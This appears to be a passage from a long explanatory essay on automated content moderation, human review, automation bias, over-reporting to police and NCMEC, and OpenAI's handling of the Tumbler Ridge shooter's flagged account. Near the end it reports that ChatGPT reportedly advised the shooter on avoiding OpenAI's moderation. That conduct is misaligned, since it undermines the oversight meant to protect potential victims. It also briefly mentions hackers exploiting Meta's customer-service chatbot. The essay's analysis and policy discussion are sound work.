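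The Dutch data protection authority took a similar position on lost livelihoods when it fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated suspensions and deactivations of drivers between 2018 and 2022. Its vice-chair, Monique Verdier, said a person should first review decisions with such serious consequences, according to Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Uber says that the suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations.

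A suicide-risk flag can trigger a helpline message without human review, but a person needs to review the flag before the service requests a police visit, unless the danger appears so immediate that even a short wait would be reckless. A service that requests such visits should keep trained reviewers on duty at all hours.

For spam, ordinary nudity and most insults, a platform can reasonably act first and correct its mistakes quickly. It can also immediately block an exact match to a carefully vetted abuse image. Permanently closing the account that uploaded the image is a separate decision, because the match can't show whether the owner or an intruder uploaded it.

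In many of these cases, a temporary hold would allow both fast action and human review. The service could hide the content and suspend the account for a few days while a person examined it, and the owner could still download their files and explain what happened. Meta told the Oversight Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for policy violations, and that the only restriction before permanent closure is a ban on live broadcasting, a feature open only to users with more than 1,000 followers.

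## What experiments and appeal records show about human review

A reviewer with enough authority, time and information can still miss a wrong label because of *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Experiments can measure this bias under controlled conditions, while platforms' appeal records give a rougher idea of how often a second review changes a decision.

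### Do people correct a machine's mistakes?

In 2022 Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight anyway makes faulty algorithms look legitimate. Green wanted agencies to adopt an algorithm only after producing evidence that their form of oversight works.

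More recent experiments show how much depends on the task. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 US crowd workers check figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure that was correct "according to the AI", and had to accept or reject the figure. The researchers had actually prepared the figures by hand to control the errors. They measured performance on the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

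Some participants, chosen at random, had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the other participants, both wrong and right, so they missed more errors but were slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%). That difference in accuracy disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Participants who had earlier expressed favourable views of AI missed more errors than sceptics did, though this is only a correlation.

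The type of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. Moderators may have a similar weakness, since it is much harder to notice that a policy permits a particular quotation than to see that a supposed photograph is a drawing.

The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it can't show how many errors people missed because of the AI. The results do suggest that, as a simple precaution, a company could ask moderators for the same short explanation whether they confirm or overturn a label. If only overturning requires an explanation, confirming is less work.

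*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared ways of presenting an AI's answers to questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The model alone got 60% right. Participants who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, and showing them its estimated probabilities didn't help. With explanations written by a language model, participants scored 72.5%, the best result. They accepted 89.2% of the model's correct answers but corrected only 47.5% of its wrong ones.

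People who check AI output as part of their own job may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used workers on Mechanical Turk, who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. When specialists did something close to their normal work, the bias was much weaker or absent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Professional moderators know their task, but a quota can give them the same reason to hurry that crowd workers have.

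Adding a person can also make a good system worse. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. The standardised difference (Hedges' *g*) was −0.23, a fairly small effect. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

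If Meta's models really make 13% fewer mistakes than its reviewers, that is a serious argument against having those reviewers recheck the same posts. It is a weaker argument against human appeals, because the reviewer may have information that wasn't available to the model, such as a doctor's message or evidence that an account was hacked.

### How many wrong labels survive review

In the earlier example, a classifier flagged 10,940 of a million posts, and 9,990 of those flags were wrong. A reviewer who clears half of the wrong flags leaves 4,995 standing, while one who clears 95% leaves about 500. Reviewers can also release correctly flagged posts by mistake, and the table assumes that each reviewer releases 5% of the 950 harmful posts.

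| Review | Wrong flags left standing | Harmful posts released | Precision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer who clears half of the wrong flags | 4,995 | about 48 | 15% |
| One reviewer who clears 95% of them | about 500 | about 48 | 64% |
| Two reviewers who each clear half; either can release a post | about 2,498 | about 93 | 26% |
| Two reviewers who each clear half; both must agree to release it | about 7,493 | about 2 | 11% |

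In all four cases, a company could truthfully say that people had reviewed every label. A police officer or another platform that receives such a label therefore needs to know how many mistakes the reviewers usually catch. If moderators did only as well as the LSAT participants with the best support, they would leave about 5,245 wrong flags in place and clear about 103 harmful posts.

The rows for two reviewers assume that their mistakes are unrelated. If the second reviewer sees the first one's decision, or both learned the same misreading of a policy, they will tend to miss the same errors. A second reviewer who copies the first leaves all 4,995 wrong flags in place. Even with independent reviewers, the company has to choose which error it would rather make. It can protect innocent users by letting either reviewer stop a permanent ban, and possible victims by requiring both reviewers to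 agree before releasing a suspected threat.

Improving the classifier can make the reviewers' task harder in one respect, because people are worse at finding things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a target object in cluttered pictures. People missed the target 7% of the time when it appeared in half of the pictures, and 30% when it appeared in one in a hundred. More than half of the scored figures in Beck's experiment were wrong, but only about one in ten of Meta's enforcement actions is. Moderators who nearly always see correct labels might miss more errors than Beck's participants did.

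### Why appeal records don't measure overall error

Platforms reverse many of the decisions that users contest. In the DSA's first two years, they reversed 30% of 165 million decisions that users appealed through internal complaints, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog analysis of the largest platforms' reports, gives a reversal rate of 39.1% for 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025, counting partial reversals.

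The rate was 46.2% at TikTok, 9.6% at YouTube and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. A low rate could mean that a platform makes few mistakes or that its reviewers rarely admit them, and readers can't tell which from the reports. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but not their outcomes.

The data also have flaws. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked eight large platforms' first reports under a common EU template, all covering the same six months. They found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight. For example, YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

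EU users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under Article 21 of the DSA, whose decisions don't bind the platform. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases where it could review the content. In another 7,378 cases, or 72% of the total, it ruled for the user by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content. Counting these defaults as mistakes would raise the overturn rate to 88%, even though the centre hadn't examined the posts or accounts.

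Even the 59% is weak evidence about wrong harm labels, because most of those cases were complaints that a platform had left a harmful post up. For posts that platforms had removed, the overturn rate was 52% of nearly 600 cases. For suspended accounts it was 35%, but the Centre could review fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes. The Centre also doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts, so someone banned over abuse images that an intruder posted could not appeal there.

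User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. But Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that 66% of its decisions in disputes about restricted content were based on missing information. Some of these researchers work for User Rights, and platforms pay the fees for such proceedings, so the group has an interest in showing that the system is useful. Platforms also don't always act on a favourable ruling. By User Rights' count, the final treatment of the content matched its recommendation almost 90% of the time at TikTok and about 13% of the time at Meta's platforms.

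None of these rates measures the share of all labels that are wrong. People who know they broke a rule may not bother to appeal, which raises the reversal rate. Some users who did nothing wrong may not know they can appeal, or may give up after a first refusal. In the second half of 2025, users submitted only about 15,000 disputes to outside bodies, roughly one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided.

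Reversals can nevertheless establish a minimum number of mistakes. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) work this out for removals in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*. When a platform reverses a removal on appeal, it accepts that the removal was wrong, so there must be at least as many wrong removals as correct reversals. In their example, a platform promises to get no more than 3% of removals wrong, then reverses 47,000 out of a million. If all those reversals were correct, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. The platform therefore broke its promise unless more than 36% of the reversals were mistaken.

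If users had appealed 100,000 of those removals, the reversal rate would be 47%, ten times the minimum error rate of 4.7%. The true error rate could be anywhere above that minimum, and only a sample that includes removals nobody appealed could narrow it down.

The method counts only reversals made on the original evidence. An appeal won by producing a doctor's message would not count, although from the user's point of view the label was wrong from the start. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, also point out that the DSA doesn't require platforms to declare an accuracy target in advance. Without one, outsiders can calculate the minimum but have no commitment to compare it with.

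### Comparing ways to improve review

Hiding the software's label until the reviewer has made a judgement is the most direct way to reduce automation bias. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI's advice, for example by having them decide first. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, although participants liked them less. The task was choosing healthier ingredients for meals, so the effect may be larger or smaller in moderation. Moderators also know that a post is in their queue for a reason, so a company would have to mix in posts that the software had not flagged.

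A system could instead show the reviewer a clue without a verdict. *ComplLLM* (2026) describes a system that picks out a relevant pattern in a conversation, such as "promotes violence", and shows the excerpt containing it. This can direct a hurried reviewer to the right passage, but it could also draw their attention away from a sentence that shows the post was a joke.

A second reviewer helps most when neither reviewer sees the other's decision or the original label. Companies should be careful about treating agreement between reviewers as proof of quality. Beck and colleagues warn that people who have all seen the same AI suggestion may agree because it influenced them all.

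Planted test cases, posts with a known correct answer, show how many errors each reviewer catches. Adding wrongly labelled posts also makes errors more common in the queue, which should help reviewers stay alert. Beck's experiment gives some reason for doubt, because participants who began with three wrong figures did no better on the rest than those who began with three correct ones. Telling reviewers which planted errors they missed might work better, but the experiment didn't test that. Some test cases also need to be difficult, since a moderator who spots every mislabelled drawing may still misunderstand the policy on satire.

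Random audits are the only one of these methods that can estimate the overall error rate, because they include people who never appealed. But an audit doesn't necessarily improve decisions. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5% to 10% of its draft opinions for quality review. Selection for review had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court later sent the cases back. Auditors who use the same rulebook and training as the people they check may make the same mistakes, so some auditors should come from outside the company.

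Sending reviewers only the cases on which models disagree saves the most labour. It works badly when the models share a bias, as all seven in Yue's study did with the word "you", because a comment that they all mislabelled would never reach a person. A company that uses this method should also send reviewers a random sample of the cases on which the models agree.

People can also decide in advance where to trust a model. In a 2022 experiment on content moderation, Vivian Lai and colleagues had participants write rules that identified the kinds of comments on which a model was reliable, and the model acted alone only on those comments. This *conditional delegation* performed better than the model alone. One person's rule can cover thousands of posts, but it can go out of date as slang changes, so people would have to keep testing it.

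It seems worth paying for a second reviewer on permanent bans, one who sees neither the software's label nor the first reviewer's decision. Planted test cases and random audits cost much less, and for ordinary posts they would show whether the existing review catches enough mistakes.

### The costs to reviewers and users

More human review exposes more people to disturbing material. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators involved in a lawsuit against the company. They had volunteered for the assessment, so the diagnoses can't be used to estimate how common the disorder is among moderators, but they are strong evidence that the work can come with severe harm. Aswad and colleagues count sparing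 reviewers some of the worst content among the benefits of Meta's AI systems.

Changing how images are displayed may reduce the harm to reviewers. In a 2019 experiment with working reviewers, Sowmya Karunakaran and Rashmi Ramakrishnan found that showing images in greyscale lessened their emotional impact. But a reviewer checking a medical photograph for redness would need to see it in colour. Reviewers also found fully blurred images difficult to work with.

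Better review also exposes more of users' private lives. If two people checked every flag in the earlier example, two strangers would look at each of the 9,990 harmless items. This matters little for public posts but a great deal for private files such as Mark's photograph of his son. Planted cases and audits raise the same problem if companies build them from users' files. Companies can limit the intrusion by using public or synthetic examples where possible.

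### Could a second AI hear appeals?

An automated appeal would avoid some of these drawbacks and could be much faster. TikTok received 15.4 million complaints in the EU in the second half of 2025, when it had about 3,700 moderators there. Spending 13 minutes on each complaint would have taken all of their working time. The company had cut its moderators for the region from 6,354 in October 2024, according to figures reported by Social Media Today (2026).

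Users have reported problems with automated appeals at Meta. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged her accounts for deletion over alleged fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, summarises the New York Times report on her case and says the appeal was automated. More than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

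Meta answered that older tools, not the new moderation tools, had banned all five of the accounts the newspaper asked about, but it didn't explain who or what rejected the appeals. Meta had promised that people would make the final decision on such appeals. Outsiders can't check whether it kept that promise, because it hasn't published how many of these appeals a person decided.

Athenia Rodney's case shows why rereading the content may not be enough. Rodney runs JuneteenthNY, a community group in New York, and Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Constantin reports that hackers had taken over the accounts. Rodney sent identity documents and contacted Meta staff on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the New York Times intervened. If the hackers had posted abuse material, even a perfectly accurate second model would have confirmed the label on the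 content. Clearing Rodney would also have required login records and the power to investigate who posted the material.

Successful appeals often require investigative work. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) describes a language-model system for appeals in online commerce and examines 27 real cases. The 19 that ended in a reversal involved an average of 4.9 investigative steps, compared with 2 in the others. In the reversed cases, 81% of the checks the system recommended matched something a human checker had done. The sample is very small, but the results suggest that AI could help reviewers work out what evidence to look for.

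Supporters of AI appeals can argue that the second system need not repeat the first one's mistakes. A company could use a different model, give it the user's explanation and hide the original label. Such a system might read a long conversation more thoroughly than a moderator who has one minute to review it. If tests on real appeals showed that it corrected more wrong labels and restored fewer harmful accounts than human reviewers did, requiring human review would leave more users wrongly punished.

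Opponents can reply that a different model may still have learned from the same reviewers' past decisions and could repeat their errors. Because an appeals model reads explanations written by users, abusers could also try to manipulate it. Meta has had trouble with this kind of system before. Constantin reports that hackers exploited the company's AI customer-service chatbot in a May 2026 attack on 34,000 Instagram accounts.

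A reasonable compromise would treat granting an appeal differently from refusing one. An AI could grant appeals over ordinary posts at once, since restoring a harmless comment does little harm and a later report can correct a mistake. For an appeal against a permanent ban, the AI could gather evidence, but only a person could refuse the appeal. When the label is child exploitation or a credible threat, a person should also approve the account's return, because an abuser who fools the model could immediately start contacting victims again.

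## Reporting people to the police because of flagged content

A service can reopen an account it closed by mistake, but it can't easily undo a report to the police. US law requires a provider to report child abuse material that it knows about, and investigators receive many reports they can't use. But no general law required OpenAI to report a ChatGPT user who described gun violence, and the company didn't tell the police about the user before they killed eight people.

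### Why US law encourages too many reports

Under section 2258A of the US federal criminal code, a provider must report to NCMEC once it has "actual knowledge" of facts indicating an apparent violation of CSAM laws. A provider that ignores this duty risks a fine of six or seven figures, as the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn explains in *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit*. A provider that files a wrong report faces little legal risk, because the law largely shields it from lawsuits by users.

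Providers have a strong financial incentive to report even unlikely cases, as the formula for acting on suicide-risk flags, *c* ÷ (*c* + *m*), shows. Suppose a mistaken report costs a provider $1 in staff time (*c*), and failing to report a real case costs it $999 in expected fines (*m*). The provider then minimizes its expected costs by reporting anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being abuse material. Most of the harm from mistaken reports falls on investigators and wrongly accused users, and the provider's calculation leaves that harm out.

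Real companies are unlikely to follow the formula so literally. Providers are fined for knowingly failing to report, so one that honestly judged an image to be legal should be fairly safe. But Congress didn't define "apparent", and a company lawyer who is unsure about an image has good reason to advise reporting it.

Scanning is voluntary, so a company that faced serious penalties for bad reports could stop doing it. This limits what Congress can do about such reports. Pfefferkorn thinks making it easier to sue over individual reports could lead companies to stop scanning.

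NCMEC's CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), down from nearly 36 million in 2023. The number fell partly because NCMEC began letting companies bundle related reports about a single viral incident. NCMEC says reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025. Much of that increase may be due to the REPORT Act, a 2024 law that extended mandatory reporting to trafficking, rather than to more trafficking.

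### Amazon's training data and Meta's "junk" tips

In the first half of 2025, Amazon sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of AI-related reports. Pfefferkorn writes that in January 2026, Bloomberg found the reports came from Amazon's checks on data for training its own AI models. None of the material was AI-generated, and much of it wasn't CSAM, though the reports had looked like evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images. Amazon told Bloomberg that it believed it had "over-reported these cases to NCMEC to avoid accidentally missing something", and that the reports included "a high percentage of false positives".

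Amazon's explanation is almost exactly what you would expect from the incentive. The mistake also misled people who use CyberTips to follow trends, because a count of "AI-related" reports that seemed to measure a new kind of crime was the result of one company's cautious reporting.

A month later, investigators from the US network of child exploitation task forces testified in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta that many of the company's tips were "junk". Meta replied that it had helped the police prosecute offenders for years and that the Justice Department had praised its cooperation. Both could be right, since a company can answer investigators' requests quickly and still send them many tips that lead nowhere. These investigators open the tips themselves, so their testimony is good evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't provide an error rate. The complaint is important because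 Meta sent 85% of all CyberTips in 2023.

Weak tips can still have some value. NCMEC and the police can combine reports from several companies, as the agent in *Braun* did when four reports led to one address. A tip that one company thinks is probably nothing may be the second or third about the same person, and failing to find a child who is being abused has terrible consequences.

Investigators' time is limited, so companies that over-report to avoid missing a child in danger can cause the police to reach fewer of these children. Suppose a unit receives 200 tips a month, 50 of which could lead to a child in danger, and has time to open 100. If it can't tell the tips apart beforehand, it will open about 25 of the 50. If companies then add 800 worthless tips, it will open only about five. Experienced investigators sort tips better than chance, but sorting also takes time.

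Having a person check every file before the company reports it would remove many false positives, but Pfefferkorn sees serious drawbacks. The delays would be long, more moderators would have to look at abuse, and smaller companies might not be able to hire enough of them. Moderators would still get the hardest cases wrong, since even NCMEC's staff sometimes can't tell whether a person in an image is an adult.

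Companies could improve their reports more cheaply by stating in each one whether an employee viewed the file, how the software found it and how often that software's flags prove correct. Investigators could then open the strongest reports first and would know which files might need a warrant. NCMEC could also tell each company what proportion of its reports were usable, which might have helped Amazon discover its mistake before journalists did.

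### The account that OpenAI banned but didn't report

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,700 people in northern British Columbia. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) gives the category as "furtherance of violent activities", and the Wall Street Journal reported that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence.

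Human reviewers then had to decide whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. Staff debated contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). At the time, OpenAI referred a user to the police only if there was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company concluded that the account didn't meet that threshold. It banned the account but didn't contact the RCMP.

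Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising people who return after a ban, but it found this account only after the police had named the shooter.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five students and a teaching assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the attack.

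Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI, and two days after the meeting its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), responded in a letter. OpenAI had brought in experts in mental health, behaviour and policing some months earlier, and had made its criteria for referrals more flexible. Reviewers could now refer someone who hadn't discussed a target, a method and a time, if there might still be a risk of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June.

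In the letter, OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, referrals to local helplines and better detection of banned users who return. It said it would work with the Canadian government on the referral criteria and periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violence. These changes are sensible, but the letter doesn't give the number of users OpenAI had reported under the old criteria or expected to report under the new ones.

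In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

### People looked, and it wasn't enough

Human review is the usual answer to worries about automated labels, and OpenAI had it. Software found the account, and people read the flagged content and could both ban the user and call the police. They discussed the case instead of approving whatever the software suggested. As far as outsiders can tell, the process met most of the conditions for meaningful human review.

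The outcome depended on the rule the reviewers applied, which was to look for credible and imminent planning. The attack was about eight months away. If Van Rootselaar had no definite plan in June 2025, a reviewer who found nothing imminent was applying the rule correctly. A better-trained reviewer with more time might well have reached the same result. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now report the same account supports this reading, because the facts are the same and only the criteria have changed. But the statement is weaker evidence than it seems, because she wrote it knowing what the user had gone on to do.

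Some people think the reviewers misapplied the rule. The word "credible" leaves room for judgement, and the debate among staff suggests that at least some of them thought the police should know. Outsiders can judge this better if the conversations become public.

The reviewers also lacked information that the police had. Van Rootselaar had a history of contacts with police over her mental health, according to the Associated Press. A referral from OpenAI would have let the RCMP consider her conversations alongside that history, and each might have looked more serious in light of the other. Nobody can know whether this would have prevented the attack, since the police already knew of her and would have had to decide what to do eight months before it.

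Banning the account without reporting it may have been the worst combination. It kept the user off ChatGPT only until she opened another account, and it separated her later conversations from the ones that had worried the staff. When a company is worried enough about a user to debate calling the police, it could at least make sure it recognises them if they return.

### Choosing a threshold for calling the police

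A lower threshold for referrals catches more future attackers but also sends the police to more people who would never have hurt anyone. OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to measure this trade-off, so this example uses invented ones. In it, reviewers examine 10,000 accounts that software has flagged for violence, and ten of the users will later attack someone.

| Rule for telling the police | People reported | Future attackers reported | Others reported | Future attackers missed |
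|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only users who discuss a target, a method and a time | 50 | 3 | 47 | 7 |
| Also users whose conversations worry a specialist | 1,000 | 7 | 993 | 3 |
| Every flagged user | 10,000 | 10 | 9,990 | 0 |

Moving from the first rule to the second identifies four more attackers and sends the police to 946 more people who aren't dangerous, or about 237 for each extra attacker. Moving from the second rule to the third sends them to 2,999 such people for each extra attacker. If visits prevent only half of the attacks, both figures double when counted per attack prevented. It makes sense to judge a looser rule by what its additional referrals would achieve, because the average for all referrals doesn't show how little the last few thousand add.

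Few people would object to 474 polite police visits if they prevented a school shooting, but the choice is harder if some visits end in a forced hospital stay or a violent confrontation. The users reported would include novelists, people describing a video game and people who were briefly angry. Someone whose account had been hacked might have to explain threats they never wrote.

A very low threshold could also defeat the purpose of reporting. As with suicide-risk flags, some users would stop writing down their worst thoughts. Others would move to a model they can run on their own computer, where no company reviews anything.

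Public pressure mostly pushes companies to report more. An attack that a company failed to report gets wide publicity, and the victims' families can sue. A person who gets an unnecessary visit from the police may never learn that a chatbot company caused it. OpenAI loosened its reporting criteria without publishing an estimate of how many more innocent people it would report, and few of those people are in a position to ask for one. The incentives for reporting violence could soon resemble those for reporting CSAM, even without a law that penalises companies for failing to report.

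A company can ease the trade-off by separating referrals from police visits. A specialist unit could first check a name against earlier police contacts and firearms records, and close most cases without a visit. Less urgent cases could go to a local mental health team. In Tumbler Ridge, such a check would have turned up the earlier contacts. This system would also leave the police with records on many people who had done nothing wrong, so the unit would need to delete the reports it closed.

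### The lawsuits

Seven families of victims sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in California. On 2 September 2026, lawyers announced 30 more suits on behalf of staff and students from the school (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation. British Columbia's government announced its own suit on 21 September (Mall, 2026, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*).

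The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence for not reporting the shooter's conversations. The victims and their families also accuse it of aiding and abetting her. OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and the cases concern the province's law and institutions (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

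On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT out of the public court papers. OpenAI had cited the continuing criminal investigation and privacy law, but the judge noted that neither the RCMP nor any other public body in British Columbia had asked for secrecy. She allowed the parties to black out weapon-making instructions and references to third parties. She had not yet decided whether to release the complete logs, which would let outsiders check how OpenAI's reviewers applied the old threshold.

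Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a filing that became public on 7 December, denies having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has after a patient's serious threat against an identifiable person. OpenAI also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively, and says ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. However, Mother Jones reported that the chatbot had advised her on avoiding OpenAI's moderation.

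The refusals help OpenAI against the claim that ChatGPT assisted her. They help less on whether the company should have reported her, because 1,800 refusals to one person are a long record of warning signs. If many of them came after the June ban, the software repeatedly detected dangerous requests from someone the company had already banned, and nobody connected the two accounts.

OpenAI has made a similar argument about a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI would find it harder to claim ignorance in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because staff had reviewed the account and considered calling the police. This creates an awkward incentive for companies not to examine their flags, since they can then more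 easily say they didn't know.

### How far a therapist's duty to warn applies

The therapist's duty to protect a patient's intended victim comes from a 1969 killing in California. Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at his university that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California later narrowed the duty by statute to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

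The comparison with OpenAI is reasonable in several respects. People tell ChatGPT things they tell nobody else, so the company may be the only one able to give a warning. Its staff had read the material and formed a view of it, and calling the RCMP would have taken little effort. Companies now also raise the main objection that was made to the therapist's duty, that people will stop confiding if they fear being reported. The California court took that objection seriously but decided that the victim's safety mattered more.

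But a therapist has met the patient, knows some of their history and can ask what they meant, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had only text from an account and may not have known who was typing. A therapist might have 50 patients, while O'Leary describes a service with hundreds of millions of users. Courts can also judge a therapist's decision by professional standards. No comparable standards exist for people who review chatbot conversations, although the experts OpenAI has consulted could help write some.

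The plaintiffs also have difficulty pointing to an identifiable victim. Press accounts of the flagged conversations mention gun violence scenarios but no named target. If the conversations named nobody, even a psychotherapist might have had no duty to warn under California's statute. A rule that requires a named victim works badly for attacks on schools, where the attacker may not have chosen particular people.

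In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to disclose that a man planned to kill prostitutes in Vancouver, even though the man's lawyer had arranged the interview and it was confidential. The court asked whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the risk was of serious injury or death, and whether the danger was imminent. It explained that "imminent" means urgent, and that a threat can be urgent even if the person plans to carry it out later. OpenAI's old threshold also used the word "imminent", apparently in a narrower sense.

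*Smith v. Jones* only permits disclosure, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI had a duty, but it shows that a demanding threshold can cover a threat to a group of people with no specific date. A duty that applied only when trained staff had read the conversation and concluded that the danger was serious would be closer to the therapist's duty than a duty to detect every threat. It would also have to require companies to review the most serious flags, because otherwise they could avoid the duty by not reviewing them.

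### Canada's proposed law

DLA Piper (2026) reports that Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The text published by the Parliament of Canada covers chatbots as well as social media. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person.

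The bill's sections on chatbots impose no general duty on operators to tell the police about such a user. An operator would have to give a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, a safety plan that describes "the criteria and processes, if any" for deciding whether to notify the police of a threat to someone's life. The operator would also have to report how many notifications it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. It would publish the plan without the details of individual cases or anything that might harm an investigation.

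Under those rules, Canadians could have read OpenAI's threshold and argued about the word "imminent" before the shooting. But the words "if any" suggest that an operator with no criteria could comply by saying it has none. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but regretted that it fell short of what the province wanted.

A commentary in the Epoch Times argues that the bill will have the opposite result, because unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue will lead companies to monitor more conversations and report more of them to the police. Experience with CSAM makes this a reasonable worry about any law that penalizes companies for failing to report but not for reporting wrongly. The worry is less convincing for a duty to publish criteria and totals, which would also reveal when a company reported too many people. The bill's effect will depend largely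 on the regulations, because the bill allows the government to require further measures for users who express violent intentions.

In early December, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). One useful amendment would require operators and the police to record the outcome of each notification. Without those records, a company that reported 500 people could look vigilant or reckless, because no one could tell from the total whether the police had found 50 people preparing an attack or none.

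## Who answers for a wrong or misused label

If software wrongly labels someone a danger to children, that person may want an explanation, someone to accept the blame, and money for a lost job and a lawyer. Different people may have to meet these demands. *Accountability* means explaining a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. *Blame* belongs to a person who did wrong without a good excuse. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay or accept a penalty, and it can exist without blame. For example, a manufacturer may have to pay for an injury from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care.

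Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, also separate blame from the duty to explain. A doctor who relies on software she doesn't understand can't give her patient the reasons for a diagnosis, whether or not she has done anything wrong. But they warn that blame still matters, because if everyone who runs a system has a legitimate excuse, those people have less incentive to prevent mistakes and victims are less likely to be compensated.

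### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias worked as a programmer before turning to the ethics of robots. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that when a learning machine makes a mistake, there may be nobody to hold responsible. In outline, the argument is:

1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for an outcome unless they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
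2. A learning machine follows rules that it acquired from data or experience. Its makers didn't write these rules and can't fully inspect them.
3. The makers and operators therefore can't predict or prevent a particular mistake.
4. In a growing number of cases, having an expert supervise the machine is impossible or too expensive.
5. It is therefore unjust to hold anyone responsible for these mistakes.

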